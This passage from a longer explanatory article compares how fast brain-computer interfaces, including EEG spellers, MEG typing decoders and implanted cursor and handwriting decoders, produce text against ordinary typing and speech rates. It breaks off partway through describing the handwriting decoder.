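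Renton and colleagues used a QWERTY layout with 28 keys for the alphabet, space and backspace. The keys flickered for 1.5 seconds, then paused for 0.75 seconds while the software identified the selected key and the user looked for the next one. Each selection took 2.25 seconds, about three times as long as in the record speller. In pilot tests, untrained people could not reliably reach the next key in time when the flicker and the pause lasted half a second each. Each key also displayed the last three characters the software had recognised, so users could check their text without looking away.

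Seventeen people who had never used a brain interface took part. They first looked at every key 20 times on cue, which took about 20 minutes with rests, and then typed through the whole keyboard three times without cues. Their accuracy averaged 75% and ranged from 23% to 100%. The average ITR was 1.3 bits/s (80 bits/min). Renton and colleagues considered 80% accuracy the minimum for writing, and eight people scored lower. Another person, who scored 82%, found the errors so frustrating that they chose more training instead of the writing test. People whose brains responded more strongly to the flicker, relative to background activity, tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 0.84).

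The other eight spent half an hour on a word-association task. The screen showed a common English word, and the participant typed whatever it brought to mind on a normal keyboard, then spelled it again with the speller. The researchers scored the speller's output against the typed answer. Accuracy was 84%, compared with 92% when the same people had typed through the keyboard. The ITR fell from 1.8 to 1.5 bits/s (92 bits/min), a fifth of the record speller's rate.

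Renton and colleagues suggest that the drop comes from the extra effort of remembering a phrase and searching for its letters, though they concede that the 92% baseline may have been too high. It probably was somewhat too high, because the eight participants qualified by doing well on the same test that provided the baseline, and some of them had probably been lucky. The task was easier than real writing in one respect, because participants had worked out what to write before they started selecting letters.

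The free conversation in this study was between two experienced users rather than any of the seventeen beginners. They exchanged messages for about 55 minutes, each wearing five electrodes over the visual cortex and one on the forehead that detected when they clenched their jaw to send a message. They wrote 68 messages with 349 words, about social events and using the speller. Judging by how often they used backspace, the speller's accuracy was 88% for one and 90% for the other, and their ITRs were 1.6 and 1.7 bits/s. These ITRs leave out the 22% of the time they spent reading. Over the whole conversation they wrote 824 and 907 characters, which is roughly three words per minute each, or 0.25 and 0.27 bits/s on the text scale.

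All of this ran in real time. One drawback is that the software picks a key after every burst of flicker, even if the user has paused to think. *Asynchronous non-invasive high-speed BCI speller with robust non-control state detection* describes a 2019 speller that waits until it detects an attempt to select something. When its ten users were not trying to select anything, it made a false selection about once every 13 minutes. They also copied "Asynchron BCI" three times in real time on a 55-key German keyboard and had to correct their errors with backspace. Their selections were 98.2% accurate and took 4.2 seconds on average. They were again copying a set phrase, so the result is better evidence of how reliable the speller is than of how fast people compose text with it.

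### Spellers that use the P300 or imagined movement

P300 spellers are slower than flicker spellers because they usually need several rounds of flashes per letter. Renton and colleagues put the first P300 speller at 0.2 bits/s (12 bits/min), or about 2.3 characters a minute. That is 0.04 bits/s on the text scale, or half a word a minute.

Later P300 spellers are faster but still slow. In the 2011 experiment that Speier and colleagues reanalysed, 24 people using a live speller wrote at 0.05 bits/s on the text scale, or 0.09 with word prediction, which is about one word per minute at best. Parthasarathy and colleagues reported an ITR of 0.87 bits/s, but from a simulation in which nobody was writing. That rate corresponds to about ten letters a minute, or 0.17 bits/s of text, and word suggestions raise it to roughly 0.24.

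Results for patients vary widely. In *Comparison of Classification Methods for P300 Brain-Computer Interface on Disabled Subjects* (2011), two participants spelled almost perfectly after ten rounds of flashes per letter. Two others got only about half their letters right after 15 rounds, compared with 2.7% by guessing. These two had motor aphasia, a difficulty in producing language that can follow a stroke, and the condition may delay the P300 response to letters. If a round takes 1.5 seconds, as in Parthasarathy's simulation, the two best participants could write at most four letters a minute, or 0.07 bits/s, and the two weakest could not finish a word.

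Interfaces based on imagined movement need no flashing display, which makes them attractive for people who cannot control their gaze. When someone imagines moving their right hand, certain brain rhythms weaken over the left motor cortex, and software can distinguish this from an imagined movement of the left hand or the feet. The signal is weak and takes seconds to read. *Brain-to-Text Decoding* (Lévy, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites a public benchmark in which software classified EEG recordings of four types of imagined movement correctly 43.3% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

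At that accuracy, each choice conveys 0.11 bits. Assuming a choice takes four seconds, the ITR would be 0.03 bits/s. The text rate would be zero, because more than half the choices would be wrong. The benchmark used existing recordings, so users had no feedback, and a trained user in a live test may do considerably better. But even a user who never made a mistake would write only five letters a minute, or 0.08 bits/s, at four seconds per choice, because each letter takes three choices among four options (4 × 4 × 4 = 64 combinations, enough for the alphabet and some punctuation).

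### Decoding the keys a person presses

Users would not need to select letters if software could recognise each letter from the brain activity behind typing or writing it. Lévy and colleagues, most of whom work at the technology company Meta, tried this with 35 healthy, skilled typists in Spain. They recorded 20 with EEG and 20 with magnetoencephalography (MEG), including five with both. MEG sensors outside the head measure the brain's magnetic field, which the skull distorts much less than the electrical signals that EEG measures.

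Participants read a Spanish sentence one word at a time, waited 1.5 seconds and then typed it from memory without seeing the text. The decoder, Brain2Qwerty, uses half a second of data around each key press. One neural network predicts the key, another revises the predictions using the whole sentence, and a language model trained on the Spanish Wikipedia gives more weight to likely sequences of letters.

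They measured the character error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra characters divided by the length of the intended text. It was 32% with MEG and 67% with EEG. The best MEG participant had a rate of 19% and the best EEG participant 61%. In the version later published in *Nature Neuroscience*, the rates are 29% with MEG and 65% with EEG, according to The Decoder's *Meta's non-invasive brain-to-text AI is closing the gap with surgical implants*. With EEG, the output seldom made sense. Even in one of the best examples, "EL PROCESADOR EJECUTA LA INSTRUCCION" (the processor executes the instruction) came out as "LAS CORRIDA PERITA LA INSTRUCCION".

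The decoder was told exactly when each key press happened, and the rhythm of typing might reveal some of the letters. *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text* (2026) tested this by replacing the MEG data with artificial signals that kept only the alignment with the key presses. Accuracy, averaged over characters so that common ones did not dominate, fell from 34.9% to 6.8%, close to the 3.45% expected by chance. So the decoder does use brain activity, at least with MEG. Its wrong guesses tended to be keys near the right one, and Lévy and colleagues conclude that it relies mainly on signals for moving the fingers.

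Brain2Qwerty did not run in real time. It needed the times of the key presses, and it produced text only after each sentence was complete.

Meta's second version, from June 2026, uses only MEG, so there is no newer EEG result to compare with the 65%. Zhang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Accurate Decoding of Natural Sentences from Non-Invasive Brain Recordings*, recorded nine people for ten hours each while they typed 22,000 sentences in total. The new decoder doesn't need to know when the keys were pressed. It got 39% of words wrong on average, and for the best participant about half the sentences had at most one wrong word.

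Much of that gain depends on a large language model, which Zhang and colleagues trained further on the brain data. Without any language model, 55% of words were wrong. A simpler model based on letter sequences lowered this to 43%, and the large one to 39%. But the large model got more characters wrong than the simpler one, 31% against 26%. *Myovox* (2026), a paper on decoding speech from facial muscles, suggests this is because the large model writes the sentence from scratch, so it can depart from the letters that the decoder found. The Decoder reports a case where the person typed "cars are not allowed on this road" and the system produced "had she not fallen down the stairs". A reader would have no reason to suspect a mistake, so the user needs a way to check each sentence, which takes time that the error rates don't include.

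Sources disagree on whether the second version works in real time. Meta, in *From Brain Waves to Words* (2026), calls it "capable of real-time sentence decoding", whereas The Decoder writes that real-time use is still missing. The Next Web's *Meta’s AI reads typed sentences from the brain, no surgery required* (2026) agrees with The Decoder, partly because it says the system needs the timing of each key press, which was true only of the first version. The second version does not need the timing, which removes one obstacle to live use. But participants typed without seeing any text, so the experiment did not test whether someone could communicate with the system.

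Two other obstacles are that the MEG scanner fills a room and that the people who most need a brain interface cannot type. Lévy and colleagues suggest having patients imagine typing instead. *The 2026 PNPL Competition* (2026), which describes a contest in decoding speech from brain recordings, states that there is "currently no clear path" for patients who cannot move their fingers to use a typing decoder.

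### Decoding handwritten letters

*Neural Spelling* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used EEG alone, and participants wrote by hand instead of typing. The 2026 revision covers 28 healthy people who wrote single letters on a tablet with a stylus, 25 times each, over about two hours. The screen showed a letter for two seconds, and the participant then had three seconds to write it. During training, the software learned to match the EEG to both the pen's path and the letter's name.

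The decoder's first guess was right 33.1% of the time, against 3.8% by chance, and the right letter was among its top three guesses 57.8% of the time. With 26 possible letters, 33.1% accuracy conveys 0.68 bits per letter. That is an ITR of 0.23 bits/s over the three seconds of writing, or less than 0.1 bits/s over the whole trial of about eight seconds. The decoding was done offline, and participants physically moved the pen.

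Some of the signal may not have come from the brain. The most useful part was fast activity between 30 and 70 Hz, and the most useful electrodes were at the front of the head. Jiang and colleagues connect this with planning movements and processing language. But tense facial muscles produce activity in the same frequency range, and eye movements that follow the pen also register most strongly at the front. The researchers removed obvious traces of eye movement, but they would need a control condition to rule out the remaining eye and muscle activity.

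*Neural Spelling* also reports a 47% word error rate for whole sentences, but no participant wrote a sentence. Jiang and colleagues took 1,320 story plots, replaced letters in them with the decoder's typical mistakes and had a language model correct the text. For the 47% result, they drew replacements only from the decoder's three most likely outputs for each letter. In the real recordings, the correct letter was missing from the top three 42% of the time, so the altered text probably had fewer errors than the decoder would have produced. When they drew from all 26 letters, the word error rate rose to 71%.

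### From selections to corrected words

To convert a selection rate into words per minute, one has to allow for corrections. As in the achieved bit rate, each wrong selection cancels a correct one. If a share P of selections is correct, each selection makes an average progress of P − (1 − P) = 2P − 1 characters, and at five characters per word

words per minute = selections per minute × (2P − 1) / 5

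The eight untrained users in the word-association task made 26.7 selections per minute, one every 2.25 seconds, and 84.2% were correct. The factor 2P − 1 is 0.684, so they would have written 18.3 correct characters, or 3.7 words, per minute. That is 0.30 bits/s on the text scale, a fifth of their ITR. The seventeen participants averaged 232 characters per minute on an ordinary keyboard.

The free conversation provides a check on the formula. The two users spent about 43 of the 55 minutes typing, enough for 1,144 selections each. With accuracies of 88% and 90%, the formula predicts 869 and 915 characters. They wrote 824 and 907.

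| Interface | Real time | Selections per minute | Accuracy | Corrected words per minute | Text scale (bits/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flicker, 8 untrained users, own words | yes | 26.7 | 84% | 3.7 | 0.30 |
| Flicker, 2 experienced users, conversation (typing time only) | yes | 26.7 | 88–90% | 4.1–4.3 | 0.34–0.36 |
| 55-key speller, 10 users, set phrase | yes | 14.2 | 98% | 2.7 | 0.23 |
| P300, 24 users, 2011 (measured) | yes | – | – | 0.6–1.1 | 0.05–0.09 |
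| Handwritten letters, 28 users | no | up to 20 | 33% | 0 | 0 |
| Typing decoded from EEG, 20 users | no | 152 | about 33% | 0 | 0 |

Typing is the fastest of these by selections per minute, but with two thirds of the characters wrong, a user could never finish correcting the text. With MEG and 32% errors, the same calculation gives 11 words per minute, or 0.9 bits/s. This figure is hypothetical because it assumes the system decodes each key press, including backspace, as it happens.

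Selecting characters more slowly can speed up corrected writing if it improves accuracy enough. Renton and colleagues retrained the nine people who had not gone on to the writing test, using three seconds of flicker instead of 1.5. Accuracy rose from 60% to 78%, while the ITR fell from 0.90 to 0.84 bits/s, a difference that was not statistically significant. By the formula, someone with the group's average accuracy would go from 5.5 to 9 characters of corrected text a minute.

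## How fast people type and speak

The seventeen beginners who tested Renton and colleagues' flicker speller averaged 46 words per minute on an ordinary keyboard, which is close to normal. Eight of them went on to write with the speller, at fewer than four words per minute. People speak about three times as fast as they type. Published figures in bits per second for the same typing or speech can differ by a factor of three or more, because researchers make different assumptions about how predictable language is.

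### Typing on a keyboard

The largest study of ordinary typing is *Observations on Typing from 136 Million Keystrokes* (Dhakal, Feit and colleagues, 2018). It ran on the website of a company that offers typing courses and speed tests, where visitors could choose it over the company's own one-minute test. Participants memorised 15 English sentences from business emails and news reports, one at a time, and typed each as quickly and accurately as they could. About 406,000 people started the test and 193,000 finished. Dhakal and colleagues removed people with very high error rates, technical problems or long interruptions, which left 168,960.

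Typing speed here is the length of each finished sentence, counting five characters as a word, divided by the time between the first and last key press. This time includes fixing mistakes but not memorising the sentence. That makes the result comparable with a speller's corrected words per minute.

Participants typed 51.6 words per minute on average, with a standard deviation of 20. The slowest tenth typed below about 26 words per minute and averaged 21. The fastest tenth typed above about 78 and averaged 90. A few people reached 120 or more. Zheng and Meister cite this study when they give 120 words per minute as the speed of an "advanced typist", but that speed is exceptional, since it is more than three standard deviations above the mean and 30 words per minute faster than the average of the top tenth.

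Participants corrected most of their mistakes. About 6% of their key presses were backspace or delete, and 1.2% of the characters in the finished sentences were wrong.

The participants probably type somewhat better than the general population. Their average age was 24.5, two thirds lived in the United States, and all of them had chosen to visit a typing website. 72% had taken a typing course, compared with 43% in an earlier laboratory study. People who had taken a course were only about 5 words per minute faster than people who hadn't, so the average would be less than two words per minute lower if the share had been 43%. The effect of people's interest in typing is harder to estimate, because the study had no comparison group without that interest.

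### Typing and dictating on a phone

Palin, Feit and colleagues (2019), in *How do People Type on Mobile Devices?*, gave 37,370 phone users the same kind of test, using the same pool of sentences. The phone users averaged 36.2 words per minute, about 15 fewer than people typing on a physical keyboard, and left twice as many errors in the text (2.3%). The fastest exceeded 80 words per minute. People who typed with both thumbs averaged 38 words per minute, and those who used one index finger averaged 25 to 27.

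This sample was also young and interested in typing. To see how much that mattered, Palin and colleagues selected 1,475 Americans who matched the US population in age, gender and phone operating system. This group averaged 36.0 words per minute, almost the same as the full sample. However, its members had also chosen to take a typing test, and the matching doesn't correct for that.

Phone typing speeds also indicate how much a language model helps people who can type without one. Participants who relied on autocorrection averaged 43 words per minute, those who used no aids averaged 35, and those who picked suggested words from a list averaged 33. Participants chose their own aids, so slower typists may have used suggestions more often. But looking away from the keys to read a list also takes time, as it would with a brain interface.

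Dictation is much faster than typing. Ruan, Wobbrock and colleagues (2017), in *Comparing Speech and Keyboard Text Entry for Short Messages in Two Languages*, had 48 university students copy short phrases on an iPhone, by typing and by speaking to a recogniser made by Baidu. Half worked in English and half in Mandarin, each in their native language. English speakers reached 153 words per minute by voice and 52 by typing. Mandarin speakers reached 123 and 43. The finished English texts had errors in 0.55% of characters after dictation and 0.35% after typing.

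The students typed on the phone as fast as Dhakal's volunteers typed on full keyboards, and much faster than Palin's phone users. They were practised phone users, supervised in a quiet room with autocorrection on. Ruan and colleagues wanted to measure each method's best performance, so the students' typing speed is a poor guide to ordinary phone use. These conditions also favoured dictation, which would suffer from background noise.

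Dictation speed depends on the software as well as the speaker. Ruan and colleagues cite a 1999 experiment in which people copying text by voice reached 13.6 words per minute, less than half their speed with a keyboard and mouse. People could talk as fast in 1999 as in 2017, but the speech recognisers made so many mistakes that users spent most of their time correcting them. Errors also slow down brain interfaces that decode speech.

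All of these tests involved copying. *Comparing Smartphone Speech Recognition and Touchscreen Typing for Composition and Transcription* (Foley, Casiez and Vogel, 2020) also tested people making up their own sentences. Each of the 28 participants saw three pictures, such as a boy, a boat and a cat, and composed a short sentence connecting them. On a later day they copied a mixture of their own sentences and other participants'.

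| Task | Method | Preparation (s) | Total time (s) | Words per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | Typing | 1.2 | 16.9 | 48 |
| Copying | Dictation | 1.8 | 9.3 | 157 |
| Composing | Typing | 5.3 | 29.2 | 35 |
| Composing | Dictation | 11.0 | 20.8 | 117 |

The words per minute leave out preparation time. Composing lowered the speed of both methods by about a quarter, and people prepared twice as long before speaking as before typing, because they had to work out the sentence first. Dictation still took 29% less time overall. The composed sentences averaged 58 characters, so counting preparation lowers dictation to about 33 words per minute and typing to 24. This reduces dictation's speed advantage from more than three times to less than one and a half times. Preparation would probably take up a smaller share of the time in a long message about a familiar subject, because these sentences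 were short and the pictures gave people something to work out.

### The typist in bits per second

A typist at 120 words per minute makes 10 keystrokes a second. That is 10 bits/s on the text scale of 1 bit per character, or 6 to 13 bits/s across Shannon's range of 0.6 to 1.3 bits per character. The average typist in Dhakal's study types at 4.3 bits/s, and the fastest tenth type at 7.5 bits/s. The average phone typist types at 3.0 bits/s.

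The same 10 keystrokes a second give a much higher figure on the selection scale. A keyboard with 32 equally likely keys would convey 5 bits per keystroke, or 50 bits/s for the exceptional typist and 21 bits/s for the average one. The EEG record of 7.9 bits/s is more than a third of the average typist's rate and about a sixth of the exceptional typist's.

The 50 bits/s figure is misleading because typists slow down sharply on random characters, and Dhakal's measurements suggest why. The average participant held a key down for 116 milliseconds, but fast typists started a new key press about every 120 milliseconds, leaving almost no gap between presses. They manage this by pressing the next key with one finger before another has released the last. The fastest tenth of typists overlapped half of their keystrokes this way, compared with 8% for the slowest tenth. Apart from the time between keystrokes,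 the share of overlapping key presses correlated more strongly with typing speed than anything else Dhakal and colleagues measured (a correlation of 0.73).

To overlap key presses, a typist must know the next letter before finishing the current one. Fast typists took 109 milliseconds between two letters typed with different hands but 145 milliseconds to type the same letter twice, because the finger had to come up before it could go down again. Slow typists were faster at repeating a letter, taking 231 milliseconds compared with 409 for letters typed with different hands. So fast typists gain their speed by preparing several movements at once, which they can do because they have typed the same words and letter pairs thousands of times. Random characters contain few such familiar sequences.

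Dhakal's participants typed only ordinary sentences, so their data can't show how much slower people type random characters. Zheng and Meister list about 5 bits/s for choice-reaction experiments, in which people respond to unpredictable signals, for example by pressing the key that belongs to each light. That is probably too low for a typist, who can see several random characters ahead instead of waiting for each signal. A very fast typist's true rate on the selection scale should therefore be between 5 and 50 bits/s, and narrowing that range would take a test with random characters.

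### Speech in 17 languages

The most widely cited figure for speech is 39 bits/s, from *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency* (Coupé, Oh and colleagues, 2019). They compared 17 languages from nine families, including English, Basque, Japanese, Vietnamese, Turkish and Finnish, to find out whether languages with less information per syllable are spoken faster to compensate.

Coupé and colleagues measured speaking speed by recording 170 people reading 15 short texts aloud in their native language. The texts had the same content in every language. Speakers read each one silently and then aloud at least twice, to reduce mistakes. The researchers cut out every pause longer than 150 milliseconds and divided the number of syllables by the remaining time. They counted the syllables in the dictionary pronunciation, so "probably" counts as three even if the speaker says "probly". The average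 was 6.6 syllables a second, and individuals ranged from 4.3 to 9.1.

They estimated the information per syllable from separate, large collections of written text in each language. The measure is the conditional entropy

H = −Σ p(x, y) log₂ (p(x, y) / p(x))

Here x is the previous syllable in the same word, or a marker for the start of a word, and y is the syllable that follows. The fraction p(x, y) / p(x) is the probability of y after x, so a syllable that nearly always follows x adds almost nothing to the sum. The results ranged from 4.8 bits per syllable for Basque to 8.0 for Vietnamese. Given the previous syllable, the next one is therefore as uncertain as a choice among about 28 equally likely syllables in Basque and 256 in Vietnamese.

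Multiplying syllables per second by bits per syllable gives the information rate, which averaged 39 bits/s with a standard deviation of 5. Languages with less information per syllable tended to be spoken faster, with a correlation of −0.71. Co-author Dan Dediu said in Language Magazine that syllables come about one and a half times as fast in Japanese and Spanish as in Vietnamese and Thai. To reach 39 bits/s, a Basque speaker needs 8.2 syllables per second and a Vietnamese speaker needs 4.9.

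The compensation is only partial. Across speakers and languages, information rates varied by 13% around their mean, compared with 17% for syllable rates. Coupé and colleagues suggest that languages settle near a rate that suits both speakers and listeners, because dense syllables spoken fast would be hard to plan and follow, while sparse syllables spoken slowly would make people hold each message in memory for longer.

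Coupé and colleagues used their recordings to check whether their entropy measure, which comes from written text, reflects how much meaning a speaker gets across. Every language had the same 15 texts, so a language that conveys more per syllable should need fewer syllables for them. The entropy measure predicted this with a correlation of 0.91. This supports the ranking of the languages, but it doesn't show that the absolute number of bits is right, because the correlation would be just as strong if every figure were half as large.

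### Why speech comes out at both 13 and 39 bits per second

Zheng and Meister list both figures in the same table. Their 13 bits/s is the text-scale rate for 160 words per minute, the recommended pace for narrating a presentation. Both calculations are correct, but they are for different speaking speeds and are based on different assumptions about what the listener can predict.

Shannon's estimate of one bit per character comes from people who could use everything they had read so far, including the grammar and the subject. The entropy measure used by Coupé and colleagues takes only the previous syllable of the same word as context. In "the United States", "United" therefore has no effect on the measured predictability of "States", although most readers would have guessed the word. Coupé and colleagues restricted the context because some of their text collections listed only how often each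 word occurs. They say a longer context would be a natural extension.

The table applies three assumptions to one narrator speaking English at 160 words per minute. English typically has about 1.5 syllables per word, so the narrator speaks about 4 syllables a second.

| What the listener can use to predict the next syllable | Bits per syllable | Rate (bits/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (all of nearly 7,000 English syllables equally likely) | 12.8 | 51 |
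| The previous syllable in the word | 5.9 | 24 |
| All the preceding text | 3.3 | 13 |

The 5.9 figure is the average for the 17 languages. English has one of the larger sets of distinct syllables, so its figure is probably higher. The 51 bits/s figure overstates the rate of speech, just as 50 bits/s overstates the rate of typing, because nobody could follow random syllables at that pace.

The remaining gap, from 24 to 39 bits/s, comes from speed. Coupé's speakers read familiar texts at their normal pace with the longer pauses cut out, which gave 6.6 syllables a second, compared with the narrator's 4. An English speaker talking at that rate without pausing would say 265 words per minute, or 22 bits/s on the text scale. People pause to breathe and to let listeners catch up, so a BCI meant to match speech should be compared with a rate that includes pauses.

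Neither figure is directly comparable with a speller's ITR, because ITR assumes equally likely targets. Dividing 39 bits/s by the EEG record of 7.9 bits/s would suggest that speech is five times as fast. But if the users of the record speller had picked letters as quickly and accurately as they picked targets on cue, they would have written about 14 corrected words per minute, and the narrator is almost 12 times as fast. Converting both speech and speller rates to words per minute, or to the text scale, avoids the problem.

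### The rates a brain interface has to match

These are the benchmarks in words per minute and on the text scale.

| Benchmark | Words per minute | Text scale (bits/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Average phone typist, copying | 36 | 3.0 |
| Average typist, copying | 52 | 4.3 |
| Fastest tenth of typists, copying | 90 | 7.5 |
| Exceptional typist, copying | 120 | 10 |
| Dictation on a phone, composing | 117 | 9.7 |
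| Dictation on a phone, copying | 153 | 12.8 |
| Narrator at a comfortable pace | 160 | 13.3 |

A BCI has to reach about 50 words per minute to match an average typist, 90 to match a fast typist, and about 150 to 160 to match a speaker. It also has to make few errors, because the typists and dictating students left at most about 1% of characters wrong. Interfaces tested with people's own words, such as the flicker speller at 3.7 words per minute, are best compared with Foley's composing task, in which people reached 35 words per minute typing on a phone and 117 dictating.

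A gaze-based speller that picks one letter at a time cannot reach even the phone typist's rate, because each eye movement takes half a second, which limits the speller to 24 words per minute. At that pace, each selection would have to produce more than two characters to match the average typist and almost seven, more than a whole word, to match the narrator. Interfaces that decode attempted movements or speech directly don't have this limit, because the user doesn't have to look at each letter.

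## Implanted decoders of cursor movement, handwriting and typing

When a spinal cord injury or ALS paralyzes a hand, the part of the motor cortex that controls it can keep working, and neurons there still fire in patterns that depend on the movement the person attempts. Researchers have used these patterns to steer a cursor, recognise handwritten letters and press the keys of an imaginary keyboard. Neuralink claims 40 words per minute, but the fastest published system writes 22, about six times the 3.7 that untrained users reached with a flicker speller.

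### From firing rates to a moving cursor

Many neurons in the hand area fire fastest when a person tries to move in one direction and slowest for the opposite direction. A medium rate from one neuron could mean a slow movement in its preferred direction or a fast one at an angle to it. With a hundred neurons that have different preferred directions, software can work out both the direction and the speed.

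Pandarinath and colleagues fitted their decoder in two rounds. In the first, the two participants without useful hand movement tried to move along with a cursor as it followed pre-programmed paths, and the software learned from the paired firing rates and velocities. The participants then steered the cursor with this rough decoder. Because the cursor's actual path included the decoder's mistakes, the software refitted it on the assumption that they had been aiming straight at the target.

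The decoder is a Kalman filter, which weighs a prediction against new evidence. It updates the cursor's velocity every 15 milliseconds. In simplified form, the update is

v(t) = A v(t−1) + K [y(t) − C A v(t−1)]

Here v(t) is the velocity at step t, and y(t) is the list of firing rates in the latest 15 milliseconds. The term A v(t−1) is the velocity expected if the cursor keeps moving much as before, and multiplying it by C gives the firing rates expected at that velocity. The square bracket is therefore the difference between the observed and expected rates, and K sets how strongly this difference changes the velocity. A small K filters out noise but makes the cursor slow to respond. Adding up the velocities gives the cursor's position.

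Clicking needs a signal that the software can distinguish from steering. Participant T5, a 63-year-old man with a spinal cord injury, steered by imagining movements of his whole arm and clicked by trying to squeeze his left hand. Every 15 milliseconds, a second algorithm calculated the probability that he was clicking, based on his current neural activity and what he had been doing a moment earlier. The software clicked when that probability was above a threshold twice in a row. He could also select a target by holding the cursor over it for a second.

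### Scores on the grid test

In the grid test, participants select whichever square lights up, and the score is the achieved bit rate. On a grid of 36 squares, T5 averaged 3.7 bits/s. T6, a 51-year-old woman with ALS, averaged 2.2, and T7, a 54-year-old man with ALS, averaged 1.4. T7 selected squares only by holding the cursor over them for 1.5 seconds. He died, of causes unrelated to the trial, before the researchers could add clicking.

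T6 could still move her fingers and did so during the test, so her score might have depended on real movement. In further sessions she tried not to move her hand. Her finger movements shrank by a factor of seven or more, but she still averaged 2.2 bits/s.

T5 also tried a finer grid of 81 squares and averaged 4.2 bits/s. Each selection on that grid counts for 6.3 bits instead of 5.1, and he made only about 9% fewer net selections per second. The score therefore depends on the size of the grid, and the rules can change it too. *Speech motor cortex enables BCI cursor control and click* describes a version with a ten-second limit, in which running out of time counts as a failed trial. In Pandarinath's version, a participant who ran out of time lost only those seconds.

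T5's 4.2 bits/s appears to be the highest average for an implanted cursor in a peer-reviewed paper. *Chronically Stable, High‐Resolution Micro‐Electrocorticographic Brain‐Computer Interfaces for Real‐Time Motor Decoding* describes a participant who reached 4.15 bits/s on a grid of 255 targets, with electrodes that lie on the surface of the brain instead of penetrating it. But that was the best result in a 12-day experiment, so it isn't directly comparable with an average. In *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026) report 2.9 bits/s for T15, a man with ALS whose electrodes are in the speech area of the motor cortex. His attempted hand movements show up there clearly enough to steer a cursor.

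### Neuralink's cursor figures

Neuralink reports much higher rates. According to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026), the company said in January 2026 that several of the 21 people enrolled in its trials had exceeded the 8 to 10 bits/s it gives for able-bodied people using a mouse. One of them passed 10 bits/s in his first week.

The company reported these figures without giving the average across the 21 participants, the grid size or the length of the test runs, so they are best read as personal records. A record is higher than the same person's average, and a user who practises daily has many chances to set one.

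ElonX's *How does Neuralink measure the performance of its interface?*, a page on an enthusiast site, says Neuralink's first user peaked at about 8 bits/s, then reached 9.51 bits/s on the 133rd day after surgery, when only 15% of his electrodes were working. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk*, Musk called the first user's rate "twice the world record". Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant* says it is unclear which record he meant. If he meant T5's 4.2 bits/s, twice that is 8.4, which fits ElonX's figures.

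The number of electrodes does not explain the difference between Neuralink's first user and T5. 15% of the Neuralink device's 1,024 electrodes is about 150, fewer than the 192 in T5's two arrays. Better software, a finer grid or more practice might explain it. T5 had used a brain interface in nine earlier sessions over about a month, while one of Neuralink's users has the device on for up to 17 hours a day.

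### The cursor compared with the EEG speller

The grid test is the closest equivalent to the test used to set the EEG record. In both, the screen shows the user which target to choose, all targets are equally likely, and the user doesn't have to compose a message.

| | EEG flicker speller (Ming and colleagues) | Cursor implant (T5) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 10 healthy people in their 20s and 30s | 1 paralyzed man aged 63 |
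| Targets | 80–160 | 36 or 81 |
| Rate as published (bits/s) | 7.9 (ITR) | 3.7 or 4.2 (achieved bit rate) |
| Achieved bit rate (bits/s) | about 7.6 | 3.7 or 4.2 |
| Pace | fixed, 0.7–0.8 s per selection | set by the user, about 1.3 s on the 36-square grid |
| Calibration on the day | 18 looks at every target | a few short blocks, then 3 minutes before every three tests |
| Earlier experience | one session of about an hour | nine sessions |

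On published data, the EEG speller is about twice as fast. Error scoring explains little of the difference, because 92% of the EEG speller's selections were correct and using the stricter achieved bit rate lowers its speed by only about 4%. The EEG users spent longer on calibration on the day of the test (36 minutes for the fastest user), while T5 had more practice beforehand.

Most of the difference comes from the time per selection, because looking at a new target takes less time than steering a cursor to it, stopping and clicking. The EEG users also had more targets, so each selection conveyed more information.

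The people tested also differ between studies. The earlier EEG spellers that Pandarinath and colleagues list for people with motor impairments all used the P300, and none exceeded 0.6 bits/s. All three participants in their own implant study exceeded that rate. The record flicker speller has been tested only on healthy people who could hold their heads still and aim their gaze precisely, which some people with late-stage ALS cannot do.

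If Neuralink's figures hold up, its best users are faster than the EEG average of 7.9 bits/s, and the one who exceeded 10 bits/s is faster than the best EEG user, who reached 9.2. An implant also leaves users' eyes free and lets users drag, scroll and draw, none of which the grid test measures.

### Typing with a cursor

Pandarinath and colleagues also had their participants copy sentences on an on-screen keyboard without word prediction. Excluding characters they later deleted, T5 typed 39 characters per minute, T6 typed 32 and T7 typed 13.5, each with the faster of two keyboard layouts. That is 7.8, 6.3 and 2.7 words per minute, or 0.65, 0.53 and 0.23 bits/s on the text scale.

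T5 made 43 net selections per minute on the grid, a score of 3.7 bits/s, and typed almost as fast, at 39 characters per minute. By the same arithmetic, a Neuralink user who kept up 10 bits/s on a 36-key keyboard would type 23 words per minute, or 1.9 bits/s on the text scale. The real speed would probably be lower, because part of the score on a fine grid comes from having more squares than a keyboard has keys.

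T6 also wrote her own answers to conversational questions for 96 minutes over three days. She averaged 24.4 characters, or 4.9 words, per minute (0.41 bits/s), about 15% slower than when she copied text, also with her hand still. Her speed excludes any time she spent thinking about her answer before switching on the keyboard. The two experienced users of the flicker speller wrote their own messages at 4.1 to 4.3 words per minute while typing. For free writing, an implanted cursor was only slightly faster than a good EEG speller.

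Even these speeds may satisfy many patients. In a survey cited by Pandarinath and colleagues, 59% of people with ALS said they would be satisfied with a brain interface that typed 10 to 14 characters per minute. When T5 went back after two days to the head-tracking device he normally used to type, it felt "ponderously slow" compared with the cursor.

### Decoding handwriting

In *High-performance brain-to-text communication via handwriting*, Willett, Avansino and colleagues (2021) more than doubled T5's typing speed without new electrodes. They asked him to try to write by hand as if he were not paralyzed, imagining a pen and ruled paper, though his hand at most twitched.

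He began by writing each of 31 single characters (the alphabet, four punctuation marks and a space) 27 times. The neural activity for a given letter had nearly the same shape every time, once the researchers had corrected for changes in his writing speed. They could redraw the pen's path from the averaged activity, and the letters were readable. A simple classifier recognised 94.1% of the characters.

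For whole sentences, the decoder works as follows:

1. The software counts the spikes on each of the 192 electrodes in steps of 20 milliseconds and smooths the counts.
2. A recurrent neural network, a type of network that keeps a memory of what came before, turns this stream into probabilities. It estimates how likely it is that T5 is writing each of the 31 characters, and how likely it is that he has just started a new one. Its output lags by one second, so it has data on the whole letter before it must identify it.
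3. When the probability of a new character crosses a threshold, the software waits 0.3 seconds and shows the most likely character. The letter appears roughly half a second after T5 has finished it.
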